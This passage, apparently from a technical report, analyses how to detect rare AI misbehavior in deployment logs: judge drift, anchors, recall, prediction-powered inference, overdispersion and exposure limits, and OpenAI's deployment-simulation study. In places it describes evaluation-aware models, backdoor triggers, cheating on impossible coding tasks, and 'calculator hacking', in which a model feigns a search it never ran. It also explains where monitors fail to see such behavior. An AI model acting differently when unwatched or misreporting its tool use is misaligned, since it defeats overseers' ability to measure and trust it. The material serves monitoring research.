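The false-positive rate differs between kinds of text, so it can easily change by 1% when the mix of text changes. The detector of hijacked agents flagged 12% of ordinary harmless transcripts and 39% of "hard negatives", harmless transcripts that are difficult to tell from attacks. Suppose a judge flags fiction ten times as often as other text, and fiction makes up 1% of traffic. If that share grows to 1.11%, the extra false positives add as many flags as a doubling of the behavior would, even though neither the model nor the judge has changed. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for a fixed judge's loss of agreement with the human standard when the cases it evaluates change.

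Writing style can have the same effect. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to rewrite responses as bullet points, news or stories, which barely changed human judgments of their safety. The storytelling style made several automated judges more likely to label unsafe responses as safe. It also raised the false-positive rate of LLaMA Guard, Meta's safety classifier, by 0.06, which would mean 60,000 more false flags per million harmless interactions. An update that changes only a model's style could therefore look like a large shift in its behavior.

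### When the judge itself changes

Operators also replace their judges, and a provider can update a judge without telling them. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave old and new versions of three open-weight judges the same research proposals to score. The new version of Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new version of Mistral Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote specific comments on each.

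*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested five version changes and found that each shifted the average score for the same student essays, by up to 133 points on a scale of 1,000. Newer versions are not reliably more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found no robust gain between successive releases of MiniMax models. Small changes to the prompt also affect scores. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), omitting the list of valid scores changed about 30% of scores by one point.

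These studies measured quality scores rather than flags for rare misbehavior, so their figures don't translate directly into false-positive rates. Still, the figures make it seem unlikely that a new judge's false-positive rate would be within 1% of the old judge's.

The usual safeguard is to have the judge rescore a fixed set of examples, called anchors, as in Li's monitor. A change in the product can't affect old examples, so if their scores change, the judge must have changed. In Sunkavalli's study, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes, and detecting the smallest took about 100.

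Li also used anchors to decide whether an alert came from the product or the judge. If the product monitor and the anchor monitor both raised an alert within a set window, Li attributed the alert to the judge. In one test, Li lowered the judge's scores by a quarter of the scale and left the product unchanged. With 200 anchors, this rule gave the correct answer in all 60 runs on one dataset. With 50 anchors, rescored a quarter as often, it wrongly pointed to the product in 48 of the 60 runs, because the product monitor raised its alert long before the anchor monitor did.

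A few hundred anchors are too few to detect a change in the judge that would distort the count of a very rare behavior. If a new judge flags one more harmless interaction per million, the anchor set needs about 3 million harmless interactions to have a 95% chance of containing at least one extra flag. Nobody has to label these anchors by hand, because the analyst only needs to know whether the judge's flags have changed.

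A simpler method is to run the new judge on the whole baseline log and compare the two periods using the same judge. This takes extra work and is possible only if the operator has kept the log. It also cannot correct for changes in the topics or style of the text.

### Checking the flags

In two-stage screening, a judge that takes little compute flags interactions, and a more careful reviewer checks the flags. Anthropic used this structure to search 481 million transcripts, with its model Claude as the reviewer. If the reviewer is always right, no false positives remain, and the analyst has 0.9 confirmed cases per million interactions. Detecting a doubling then takes 23.5 / 0.9, or about 26, million interactions per period. At 101 flags per million, the reviewer checks roughly 2,600 interactions per period. Without the first judge, the reviewer would have to read 23.5 million.

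The number of reviews needed depends only on the share of flags that are real. An operator who can review only a tenth of the flags needs ten times as many interactions, but still about 2,600 reviews per period. At five minutes each, the reviews take about 220 hours.

Checking the flags also makes the comparison much less sensitive to changes in the first judge. Suppose the reviewer wrongly confirms 1% of the false flags. This adds one false case per million interactions, so more than half of the confirmed cases are false, and the number of interactions required rises to 46 million. But the first judge's false-positive rate would have to rise by 90%, instead of 1%, to increase the count of confirmed cases as much as a doubling of the behavior would. A rise in the reviewer's error rate from 1% to 1.9% would have the same effect.

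The reviewer's error rate has to be measured on flagged interactions, because they are harder to judge than ordinary ones. A second language model may have few false positives on ordinary traffic and still accept many of the first model's mistakes, because similar models can misread the same text in the same way. Yang and colleagues found that asking a judge several times adds little when its errors are correlated.

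If the reviewer is reliable, the first judge can be set for higher recall even though it will produce more false positives. Raising its recall to 99% and its false-positive rate to one per 1,000 would reduce the number of interactions needed only from 26 million to 24 million, while increasing the number of reviews to about 24,000 per period. The extra reviews make more sense if missing a case is dangerous, because the higher recall cuts the share of missed cases from 10% to 1%.

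### Why recall stays uncertain

Someone has to check unflagged interactions to find the cases that the first judge missed, because reviewing flags cannot reveal them. With a recall of 90%, only one in 10 million unflagged interactions is a missed case, so a reviewer who read a million would have about a 10% chance of finding one. Suppose the analyst has confirmed 0.9 cases per million and only wants to show that recall is above 50%. At a recall of 50%, there would also be 0.9 missed cases per million, so by the rule of three the reviewer would have to read about 3.3 million unflagged interactions and find none.

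This check is practical for common behaviors. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) studied posts in which AI agents disclosed information about their owners. Human annotators checked 600 flagged posts and found 137 false positives. They also checked 361 unflagged posts and found missed disclosures in six (1.7%).

The study calls this 1.7% a false negative rate, but it is the share of unflagged posts that contain a disclosure, not the share of disclosures that the classifier missed. The two can differ greatly when a behavior is rare. If a behavior occurred in one in a million interactions, a judge that never flagged anything would have a recall of zero, yet only one in a million of its unflagged interactions would contain the behavior.

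Analysts tend to estimate a judge's recall from planted cases, such as transcripts written by people or language models to show the behavior, or produced by instructing a model to misbehave. If the judge flags 90 of 100 planted cases, the 95% interval for recall runs from about 82% to 95%. This interval covers only chance variation among cases like the planted ones. Real cases may be subtler, buried in longer transcripts, or in a form that nobody thought to write, so the judge's recall on them could be far below 82%.

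Real cases found in other ways, such as through user complaints, provide a more realistic test, but there may be few of them. If the judge had flagged seven of ten such cases, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would run from 35% to 93%. Users also tend to notice obvious cases, which are probably easier for the judge too. Cases found only because the judge flagged them can't be used to estimate its recall.

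Not knowing the judge's recall is less of a problem when comparing two periods than when estimating the rate itself. If recall is the same in both periods, it cancels out of the rate ratio. But if recall falls from 90% to 45% while the behavior rate doubles, the number of confirmed cases stays the same and the analyst sees no shift. Recall may fall as models show less of their reasoning, because the judge then has less evidence.

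Uncertain recall also weakens the upper bound on the rate from a log with no confirmed cases. The rule of three becomes 3 / (*r* × *n*), so showing that the rate is below one per million takes 3.3 million interactions if recall is 90%, and 6 million if the analyst can only be sure that recall is at least 50%.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the analyst knows the judge's error rates, solving the formula for the share of flags gives an estimate of the behavior rate:

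estimated *p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, it gives (0.0001009 − 0.0001) / (0.9 − 0.0001), or one per million. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the correction for language-model judges, with *r* and *f* estimated from a human-labeled calibration set. The paper includes a simulation of a judge with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30%, using 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while uncorrected intervals almost never did.

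The correction requires the judge's error rates to be the same in the calibration set as in traffic. The behavior can be more common in the calibration set, so the analyst can include planted cases if the judge detects them at the same rate as real ones.

At one per million, the difficulty is the subtraction of *f* from *q*, two nearly equal numbers. If the analyst estimates *f* from *m* harmless interactions, that error alone gives the corrected rate a standard deviation of

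√(*f* × (1 − *f*) / *m*) / (*r* − *f*)

With a million harmless interactions labeled by hand, this is 11 per million, or 11 times the rate itself, and the estimate is negative almost half the time. Reducing it to 0.2 per million would take about 3 billion labels.

Actual calibration sets are much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often AI and human reviewers of scientific papers made similar comments. It calibrated its judge, GPT-5.4, on 164 pairs of comments. Of these, 94 were not similar, and the judge wrongly labeled three of them as similar, which puts its false-positive rate between about 0.7% and 9%. Even if the judge had made no errors on those 94 pairs, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3.2%, about 320 times the rate in the example.

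Lee and colleagues also work out when human labels are better used to calibrate a judge than to measure the rate directly. By their formula, calibration in the example gives an estimate with about 120 times the variance of counting cases in the same number of random labels. Calibration is better only if the false-positive rate is below about 0.7 per million.

Subtracting the same *f* from both periods doesn't change the difference between them, so the correction doesn't reduce the 1.96 billion interactions needed. If *f* has changed, using the same calibration for both periods can make the result worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example from biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. The judge made different errors on the two models, and a correction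 that assumed the same error rates for both put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

Before trusting a correction, Fiedler recommends checking that *r* − *f* is well above zero and similar for both models. These checks help with common outcomes but not with very rare ones. In the example, *r* − *f* is 0.8999, close to the maximum of 1, and the rise in false positives that imitates a doubling would lower it by only a millionth.

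### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines many automated labels with a small random sample that people have also labeled. A common version, PPI++, estimates the rate as

(share of real cases in the human-labeled sample) + *w* × (share of flags in all the data − share of flags in the human-labeled sample)

The second term corrects for a sample that happens to contain more or fewer flags than usual, and the weight *w* sets the size of the correction. The method needs no assumption about the judge's accuracy, because the human labels come from the same traffic. If the judge is good, the estimate varies less than an estimate based on the human labels alone.

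In the example, a random sample of 10,000 human-labeled interactions has a 99% chance of containing no real case. It contains one flag on average, and any flag in it is almost certainly false. With a weight of 1 and no real case in the sample, the estimate is 101 per million if there are no flags, about one per million if there is one, and −99 per million if there are two. Over many samples, the estimates average out to the true rate, but a single estimate is too noisy to be useful.

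PPI++ avoids these swings by choosing a better weight. Fiedler's formula puts the best weight in the example at about 0.009, the share of flags that are real. With a weight that small, the judge's labels barely affect the estimate, and the variance falls by only 0.8%. Detecting a doubling would still take about 23 million human labels per period, compared with about 2,600 if people review only the flags. If the judge had no false positives, the variance would fall by 90%.

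The main weakness is the random sample, which uses nearly all the human labels on obviously harmless interactions. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) lists variants that use labels more efficiently, including one that divides the data by how well automated labels predict human ones. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues sample riskier content more often and give it less weight in the estimate. This sampling raised the share of violations in their samples by a factor of 6 to 11.

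In its fullest form, this approach means reviewing every flag and a random sample of the unflagged interactions, which is two-stage screening with a correction for missed cases. The correction is very unstable when the behavior's rate is one per million. A sample of 100,000 unflagged interactions has a 99% chance of containing no missed case, but finding one would add ten per million to the estimated rate.

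The same limits apply to continuous monitoring. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* computes a PPI++ estimate for each batch and uses it in Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule, which raises an alert when risk exceeds a tolerance. The method guarantees a limit on false alarms however poor the judge is, but it needs some human labels in every batch.

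GLIDE's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for a software library, demonstrates the method on a common behavior. In a simulation, an assistant gives false information in 28% of conversations, and after week 15 the rate gradually rises to 63%. Each week the judge labels 100 conversations and people review 20 of them. The monitor raises an alert in week 38. For a behavior that occurs once per million conversations, a year of those human labels would have a 0.1% chance of containing even one case.

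Larger batches would not solve the problem. According to GLIDE's *Monitors*, the monitor's lower bound on the rate is the average estimate so far minus a margin. With a 5% false alarm probability, this margin is at least 3/*t* after *t* batches, however many interactions each batch contains. If the average estimate is two per million, the lower bound exceeds a baseline of one per million only when the margin is below one per million. That takes at least 3 million batches, or almost 58,000 years of weekly batches. Making each batch a single human-labeled interaction would avoid the wait between batches but would still require at least 3 million human labels.

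## Changing traffic, clustered events and situations absent from the logs

Even with a perfect judge, the behavior rate depends on what users ask as well as on how the model responds. To separate the two, an analyst can divide traffic into situations, such as coding, tax advice and role-play, and write the overall rate as a sum:

*p* = *q*₁ × *c*₁ + *q*₂ × *c*₂ + …

Here each *q* is a situation's share of traffic, and each *c* is the conditional rate, the share of interactions in that situation that show the behavior. If a behavior occurs only in role-play, in 20 of every million role-play interactions, and role-play makes up 5% of traffic, the overall rate is one per million. If role-play grows to 10% of traffic, the overall rate doubles to two per million, although the model responds to every request as before.

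The mix of conversations in real traffic can change substantially with the date and the day of the week. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, conversations about taxes were eight times as common as on an average day in May, according to a June report by Anthropic (2026) on the use of its Claude models. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% on weekends.

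Other changes in traffic last longer. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations in three months, partly because of winter holidays, while two business uses of its API, sales outreach and automated trading, at least doubled their shares. A behavior that occurred only in coursework would have become 37% rarer, and one that occurred only in automated trading would have become at least twice as common. *Bowling with ChatGPT* found a slower change, with participants using ChatGPT for more and more topics, including sensitive ones such as mental health.

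### Stratification and standardization

Stratification means comparing the two periods within each situation, or stratum. In this invented example, the model's rate of the behavior within each situation stays the same while role-play's share of traffic doubles.

| Situation | Baseline interactions | Baseline cases | Later interactions | Later cases | Rate in both periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
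| Role-play | 5 million | 80 | 10 million | 160 | 16 per million |
| Everything else | 95 million | 19 | 90 million | 18 | 0.2 per million |
| Total | 100 million | 99 | 100 million | 178 | 0.99, then 1.78 per million |

Standardization combines the strata into one rate, weighting them by the same traffic shares in both periods. With the baseline shares, the later rate is 0.05 × 16 + 0.95 × 0.2, or 0.99 per million, so the apparent rise disappears.

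The method can also reveal a change that a shift in traffic hides. If role-play had shrunk to 2.5% of traffic while its conditional rate doubled to 32 per million, the overall rate would have stayed at about one per million, but the standardized rate would have risen to 1.79 per million.

Alternatively, the analyst can apply the baseline's conditional rates to the later traffic and compare the resulting expected count, 178, with the number of cases found. This also works for continuous monitoring, because the analyst can recalculate CUSUM's expected count for each batch from that batch's mix of situations.

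Standardization loses precision when an important situation becomes rare. If role-play fell to 0.5% of traffic, 100 million interactions would contain about eight role-play cases instead of 80. Each would count ten times as much in the standardized rate, and the relative standard deviation of role-play's contribution would rise from 11% to 35%. Finer strata make this worse because many of them will have no cases.

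The analyst can compare conditional rates only for situations that occur in both periods. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) study a model that predicts whether people have jobs. It was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% accurate in Maryland. Their method divides such a drop into the parts due to a different mix of familiar inputs, different outcomes for the same inputs, and inputs that were rare or absent before. Conversations that use a newly added tool are inputs of this last kind. If the behavior occurs in them, the analyst has no baseline for judging whether the older model would have done the same.

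Standardization also corrects only for recorded differences. Cai and colleagues note that unrecorded factors and changes in user behavior can make the relation between inputs and outcomes seem to change. For example, a model might cheat only on coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. If these grow from 1% to 2% of coding tasks, the rate of cheating within coding doubles, and an analyst who has divided traffic by topic will conclude that the model has changed. Dividing the data further helps only if the analyst knows which feature matters. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes tests for whether a change is concentrated in particular subgroups and whether a shift in specific variables explains it, but these tests also work only if the relevant variables are in the data.

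### Clustered cases

Clustered cases make the count vary more than the Poisson formula allows, which statisticians call overdispersion. Cases can cluster because a user repeats a request or because one faulty setup makes an agent misbehave on every run. Medical researchers often face the same problem. *Count data, rates, rate differences, and rate ratios in meta‐analysis* explains that one event may change the rate of later events in the same patient.

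The effect is easy to calculate if cases always come in bursts of five. With an expected count of λ, the number of bursts has a Poisson distribution with a mean and variance of λ/5. The number of cases is five times the number of bursts, and multiplying a quantity by five multiplies its variance by 25:

variance = 25 × λ/5 = 5λ

This is five times the Poisson variance. In the formula for comparing two periods, the variance of the difference also becomes five times as large, so the required expected count does too:

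λ = 5 × 7.85 × (1 + *r*) / (*r* − 1)²

Detecting a doubling from one per million therefore takes about 118 million interactions per period instead of 23.5 million. An analyst who ignores the bursts and uses the ordinary test will get a false alarm about 38% of the time instead of 5%. Under the rule of three, adjusted for bursts, a log with no cases has to contain 15 million interactions instead of 3 million to show that the rate is below one per million, because bursts are five times rarer than cases.

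If bursts differ in size, the variance is the Poisson variance multiplied by the ratio of the average squared size to the average size, so large bursts have a disproportionate effect. Suppose 90% of bursts are single cases and 10% have 50 cases. The average size is 5.9, but the variance is about 43 times the Poisson variance, and detecting a doubling takes a billion interactions per period.

Judging a random sample of a larger log reduces the problem, since the sample rarely includes two cases from the same small burst. If the analyst judges a share *f* of the log and every burst has *m* cases, the variance grows by a factor of

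1 + *f* × (*m* − 1)

With a 1% sample and bursts of five, this is only 1.04. With bursts of 1,000, which a single faulty program could produce, it is still about 11.

Overdispersion can be large. *Effect of an educational intervention for telephone triage nurses on out-of-hours attendance*, a trial of training for nurses who give advice by telephone, reports a dispersion statistic of 24.2, compared with 1 under a Poisson model. With that much excess variance, detecting a doubling from one per million would take about 570 million interactions per period. In tests of language models, the cluster is often a question that the model answers several times. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, cites a finding that allowing for this clustering can more than triple the standard error, which means the same precision takes over nine times the data.

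### The negative binomial model

The usual replacement for the Poisson model lets the underlying rate vary. Suppose each week has its own behavior rate, drawn from a gamma distribution (a flexible distribution for positive numbers), and the count within a week is Poisson at that rate. The weekly count then has a negative binomial distribution. If its mean is μ, its variance is

μ + α × μ²

where α measures how much the rate varies between weeks. When α is zero, this is the Poisson variance.

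With an average of 100 cases a week and an α of 0.04, the variance is 500, and the standard deviation is 22% of the mean. Judging ten times as many interactions each week lowers the standard deviation only to 20% of the mean, because most of the variation then comes from real differences between weeks. Averaging over ten weeks instead lowers it to 7%. In this example, comparing one week with the next could not reliably detect a 10% rise, however many interactions each week contained. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that misbehavior rates vary while the same model is in use.

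*Calculating and Comparing the Annualized Relapse Rate and Estimating the Confidence Interval* illustrates the difference with two datasets, each with 162 relapses in 35 patients. The relapses are more unevenly distributed in one dataset, but the Poisson model gives the same confidence interval for both. The negative binomial model gives different intervals, but its α has to be estimated from the data. *Semi‐parametric analysis of overdispersed count and metric data with varying follow‐up times* warns that analysts can hardly verify the assumptions of such models in small samples, and a log with six confirmed cases is a very small sample for this purpose.

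A simpler remedy is to count clusters instead of cases, for example the number of users with at least one case. If the clusters are independent, the Poisson methods apply to them. With bursts of five, the analyst still needs 118 million interactions to collect 23.5 clusters. With the mixture of single cases and bursts of 50, counting clusters reduces the requirement from a billion interactions per period to 139 million, because a large burst counts the same as a single case.

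However, counting clusters can miss a real shift. If each affected user has ten cases instead of five, the behavior rate doubles but the number of affected users stays the same. The analyst also has to choose the right unit to cluster by. If one faulty tool affects thousands of users, a count by user would treat a single event as thousands.

### When the situation rarely occurs

Some of the most worrying behavior might occur only in unusual circumstances, such as when a model has access to its own weights and no one is supervising it. Exposure is how often the logs contain such a situation. If its share of traffic is *q*, a log of *n* interactions contains about *n* × *q* chances to observe how the model acts in it. When none of them shows the behavior, the rule of three limits the conditional rate to about

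*c* < 3 / (*n* × *q*)

The table gives this bound for two sizes of log with no cases.

| Situation's share of traffic | Bound from 3 million interactions | Bound from 3 billion interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 per 10,000 | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 per million | about 100% | 0.1% |
| 1 per billion | none | about 100% |

Three million clean interactions put the overall rate of bad behavior below one per million. But if the situation that triggers the behavior occurs only once per million interactions, they barely rule out a model that acts badly every time the situation arises.

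At one per billion, a model could change from never acting badly in the situation to always doing so, and it would take about 3 billion interactions to have a 95% chance of seeing this even once. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the general formula. To encounter the situation at least once with probability 1 − η takes

ln(1/η) / *q*

interactions, or 2,996 for a 95% chance when the situation occurs once in 1,000. Showing a shift between two periods takes more than one case. If the baseline has none, the exact test needs six, and having an 80% chance of six takes about 7.9 billion later interactions.

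Consumer ChatGPT traffic in June 2025 reached 3 billion messages in 27 hours, but judging 3 billion interactions at a million a day would take eight years. An analyst who can recognize the situation automatically can search the whole log for it and judge only the few interactions found. This reduces the amount of judging but not the size of the log needed, and it works only for situations that someone has thought to define.

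Past logs are even less informative if the situation is about to become common. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car that rarely meets snow in testing and then goes to an owner in a snowy region. Suppose a situation occurs once per billion interactions in the old log and will occur once per 1,000 after a product launch. A model that always acts badly in it would then do so 1,000 times per million interactions. Srivastava proves that an estimate of the future rate from *n* old interactions must have an average error of at least

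(*δ* / 4) × (1 − *q*)^*n*

for either this model or a safe one, where *δ* is the situation's future share. With 100 million old interactions, that is about 226 per million.

### Why some models produce identical logs

When *q* is zero, more data do not help. The probability of a log is the product of the probabilities of its inputs and of the model's response to each input. If two models differ only in how they respond to a situation that never occurs in the logs, all these probabilities are the same for both models, so the likelihood ratio is 1 for every possible log. Any rule for raising alerts therefore has the same chance of raising one for either model. If its false alarm probability is 5%, its power to detect a change from one model to the other is also 5%, however many interactions the log holds.

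Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, applies this argument to safety tests, where the missing situation is ordinary use outside a test. He fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt clearly signaled an evaluation and to behave differently when the same intent was only implied. Tests with the clear signal could not distinguish this model from one that always complies. Santos-Grueiro still considers behavioral tests useful for finding specific failures and bounding how often a model fails under the tested conditions.

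The argument is certain, but how often it applies is an empirical question. Srivastava notes that such proofs use worst-case models and do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. A model that has become more willing to deceive in one situation may well become slightly more deceptive in similar ones, which would leave evidence in the logs, though that evidence may be weak. If the side effect were a 10% rise in a behavior that occurs once per million interactions, detecting it would take 1.65 billion interactions per period. A model with a backdoor, a hidden phrase that switches on misbehavior, is closer to the worst case because a tester would have to guess the phrase, as *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) explains.

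### Traffic that operators do not record

A situation can be common in use but absent from an analyst's logs. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* drew its ChatGPT data only from users who allow OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models. It left out Temporary Chats, employee traffic, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, Codex and conversations with file attachments.

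Even a small gap in the logs can matter when a behavior is very rare. Suppose an operator records 99% of its traffic, checks 3 million of the recorded interactions and finds no cases. The rate in the recorded traffic is probably below one per million, but without further assumptions the overall rate could be as high as 1%, or 10,000 per million. To get a lower figure, the analyst has to assume that the model behaves similarly in the unrecorded traffic. That is doubtful when users decide what to exclude, because someone who is misusing a system has a reason to choose a temporary chat or delete the conversation. The system might also behave differently if it can tell that it isn't being recorded.

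Business customers often pay for their data not to be stored. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* states that the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days by default, with some exceptions. An analyst comparing this year's traffic with last year's would then have the old counts but not the old text, and so could not apply a new judge to it. For some customers, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers but stores no inputs or outputs, except to comply with the law or address misuse. The operator can still count flags, but reviewers have no text to check which flags are correct.

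These rules changed several times in 2026. From June 9, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* required 30 days of storage for its most capable models on every platform. The Chinese news article *OpenAI官宣：你的数据一字不留！Anthropic隔天松口：你可以自己保管* (新智元, 2026) reports Anthropic's reason, which was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt that each look harmless. The article also reports that in August OpenAI promised business customers it would keep none of their prompts or responses. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that by late November, Anthropic's business customers could keep the data on their own servers. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some companies are turning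 to open models instead. When a company runs such a model on its own computers, the developer receives no logs.

### Whether staged tests can fill the gap

Researchers can stage a rare situation instead of waiting for it to appear in the logs. If 3,000 staged runs produce no case of the behavior, the conditional rate is below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. To get the same bound from logs in which the situation occurs once per billion interactions, an operator would need 3 trillion interactions. Staging also reduces the data needed for comparisons. Detecting a rise in the conditional rate from 1% to 2% takes about 2,350 staged runs with each model. If the situation occurs once per million interactions in the logs, the same comparison takes 2.35 billion interactions per period.

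This works only if someone has thought of the situation and the staged versions cover the ways it arises in practice. The model must also have the same tools, instructions and memory as in deployment, which are hard to reproduce. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes simulated tests of customer-service agents at Nubank, a digital bank. The tests replaced any tool that could change something outside the conversation with a mock version that returned invented data. They caught faulty tool calls before customers encountered them, but did not test the real effects of the agents' actions.

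The most doubtful assumption is that the model acts in the test as it would in a real case. In the OpenAI study, a separate instance of GPT-5.2 read full transcripts and judged whether each came from a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations.

If a model behaved badly only when it took a situation to be real, the exposure bound would also apply to test runs. If the model recognized 98.9% of runs as tests, 3,000 runs would include only 33 that it took to be real. Finding no bad behavior in those 33 would limit the rate of bad behavior in situations it takes to be real to about 9%, instead of 0.1%. If it recognized every run as a test, the argument from identical logs would apply, and no number of runs would help. This reading is pessimistic because the judge in the study was asked directly whether it was looking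 at a test. A model working on a task may not consider the question, and may not act differently if it does.

Comparing two models requires only the weaker assumption that staged tests understate the real conditional rate by the same factor for both. That factor then cancels out of the rate ratio, as a judge's recall does. But if the newer model recognizes tests more often, its staged rate could fall while its real rate stays the same or rises.

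To predict how often the behavior will occur in deployment, the analyst must also multiply the staged rate by the situation's share of traffic. Logs can provide an upper limit on that share even if the situation never appears in them, provided that they cover the relevant traffic and the search for the situation is reliable. If none of 3 billion interactions contains the situation, its share is probably below one per billion, so even a model that always acts badly in it would probably do so less than once per billion interactions. That limit holds only while the traffic stays the same. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* warns that new abilities can create risks that old conversations do not elicit. A new tool could also make common a situation that had never occurred before.

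## OpenAI's measurements of 20 behaviors across four releases

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's researchers replayed real conversations with new versions of GPT-5 to forecast how often the models would show 20 kinds of misbehavior. This avoided having to imagine the situations in which a model might misbehave. The researchers then compared the forecasts with logs from after each release. In the GPT-5.4 logs, the rates ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies, so even the rarest behavior was about 20 times as common as a one-in-a-million behavior.

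### How deployment simulation works

The researchers drew user messages at random from recent conversations with a released model. They kept each conversation only up to that message and had a newer model write the next reply. A judge, GPT-5 Thinking, then labeled the reply for each behavior, following fixed instructions. After the newer model's release, the same judge labeled replies from its real conversations in the same way.

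Eleven of the 20 behaviors involve forbidden content, such as hate speech or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to be working in the background. The table shows the study's real conversations, all with the "Thinking" versions of the models.

| Model | Dates | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 7 to November 11, 2025 | about 200,000 |
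| GPT-5.1 | November 12 to December 9, 2025 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 to January 31, 2026 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 12 to 26, 2026 | about 700,000 |

Because of the exclusions described earlier, the rates from these 1.3 million conversations describe ordinary chat, and say little about business use or agents.

The replays looked realistic to GPT-5.2, which classified 5.1% of them as tests, about the same share as for real conversations. Each replay covers only one reply, so it can't show how a user would have reacted to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

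### Replay as a paired comparison

If the old and new models reply to the same openings, the results come in pairs. Suppose only the old model shows the behavior on *b* openings, and only the new model shows it on *c* openings. The difference between the models' total counts is then *c* − *b*, because openings where both models or neither show the behavior don't affect it. If the models' rates are equal, the behavior is equally likely to have come from either model in each of the other *b* + *c* openings, so the exact binomial test applies to them.

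The variance of the difference is about *b* + *c*, rather than the total number of cases, so pairing saves data only if the two models tend to misbehave on the same openings. Suppose ten openings in a million can trigger a behavior, and the old model shows it on 10% of them and the new model on 20%, giving rates of one and two per million. Detecting this doubling takes about 20 million shared openings, compared with 23.5 million interactions per model in separate samples. If only two openings in a million can trigger the behavior, but the old model shows it half the time and the new one every time, the rates are the same and about 8 million shared openings are enough.

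Pairing replies by conversation may help little in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a later release, compares real GPT-5.5 replies with replays of the same conversations. Accounting for the pairing did not meaningfully change the margins of error.

### The rate at which the audit would notice a new behavior

The researchers also ran an automated audit for kinds of misaligned behavior not on their list. Before looking at the GPT-5.4 logs, they predicted that no new kind would occur above a stated rate, the detectable-incidence threshold. They assumed that the audit would notice any new behavior with at least ten cases in the sample, and that there would be at most ten new behaviors. To keep the total chance of missing one at 5%, they allowed each behavior a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times in the sample.

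The threshold follows from the expected count, λ, at which the chance of nine or fewer cases is 0.5%:

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ⁹/9!) = 0.005

The solution is λ ≈ 20. Dividing by the sample size gives the rate:

20 / 700,000 ≈ 2.86 per 100,000

This is about one in 35,000. Reaching one per million under the same rule would take 20 / 0.000001, or 20 million, conversations, about 29 times the sample. The rule of three gives only 3 million because it is based on a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of one behavior. For the same chance of seeing at least one case of each of ten equally rare behaviors, the sample would have to be 5.3 million.

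The audit of GPT-5.4's conversations found no new kind of misbehavior. If the assumptions hold, any new kind was rarer than 2.86 per 100,000 in those two weeks. The audit could easily have missed a new behavior that occurred at one per million, since its expected count was only 0.7.

The weakest assumption is that the audit always detects a behavior with ten cases. If it detected only half the cases and still needed to detect ten, the threshold would double to 5.7 per 100,000. The main evidence for the audit's sensitivity is that it would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. Calculator hacking means the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers describe this evidence as limited because it concerns a single, fairly common behavior.

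OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a different limit, stating that the method can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages (0.5 per 100,000). At that rate, 200,000 replays would contain about one case on average, and none 37% of the time.

The floor of one in 200,000 applies to measuring a known behavior, and discovering an unknown one with near certainty requires the higher threshold. A new behavior at the floor would be expected to appear 3.5 times in the GPT-5.4 sample, with only a 0.3% chance of appearing at least ten times. The study mentions weighted sampling as a possible way to estimate rates as low as one per million, a fifth of the floor.

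### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers compared the simulated rates of the old and new models to predict whether a behavior would become more or less common. They tested this on nine kinds of forbidden content over three releases. Thirteen rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and replay predicted the right direction for 12 of them, or 92%. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave, predicted the right direction for seven, or 54%.

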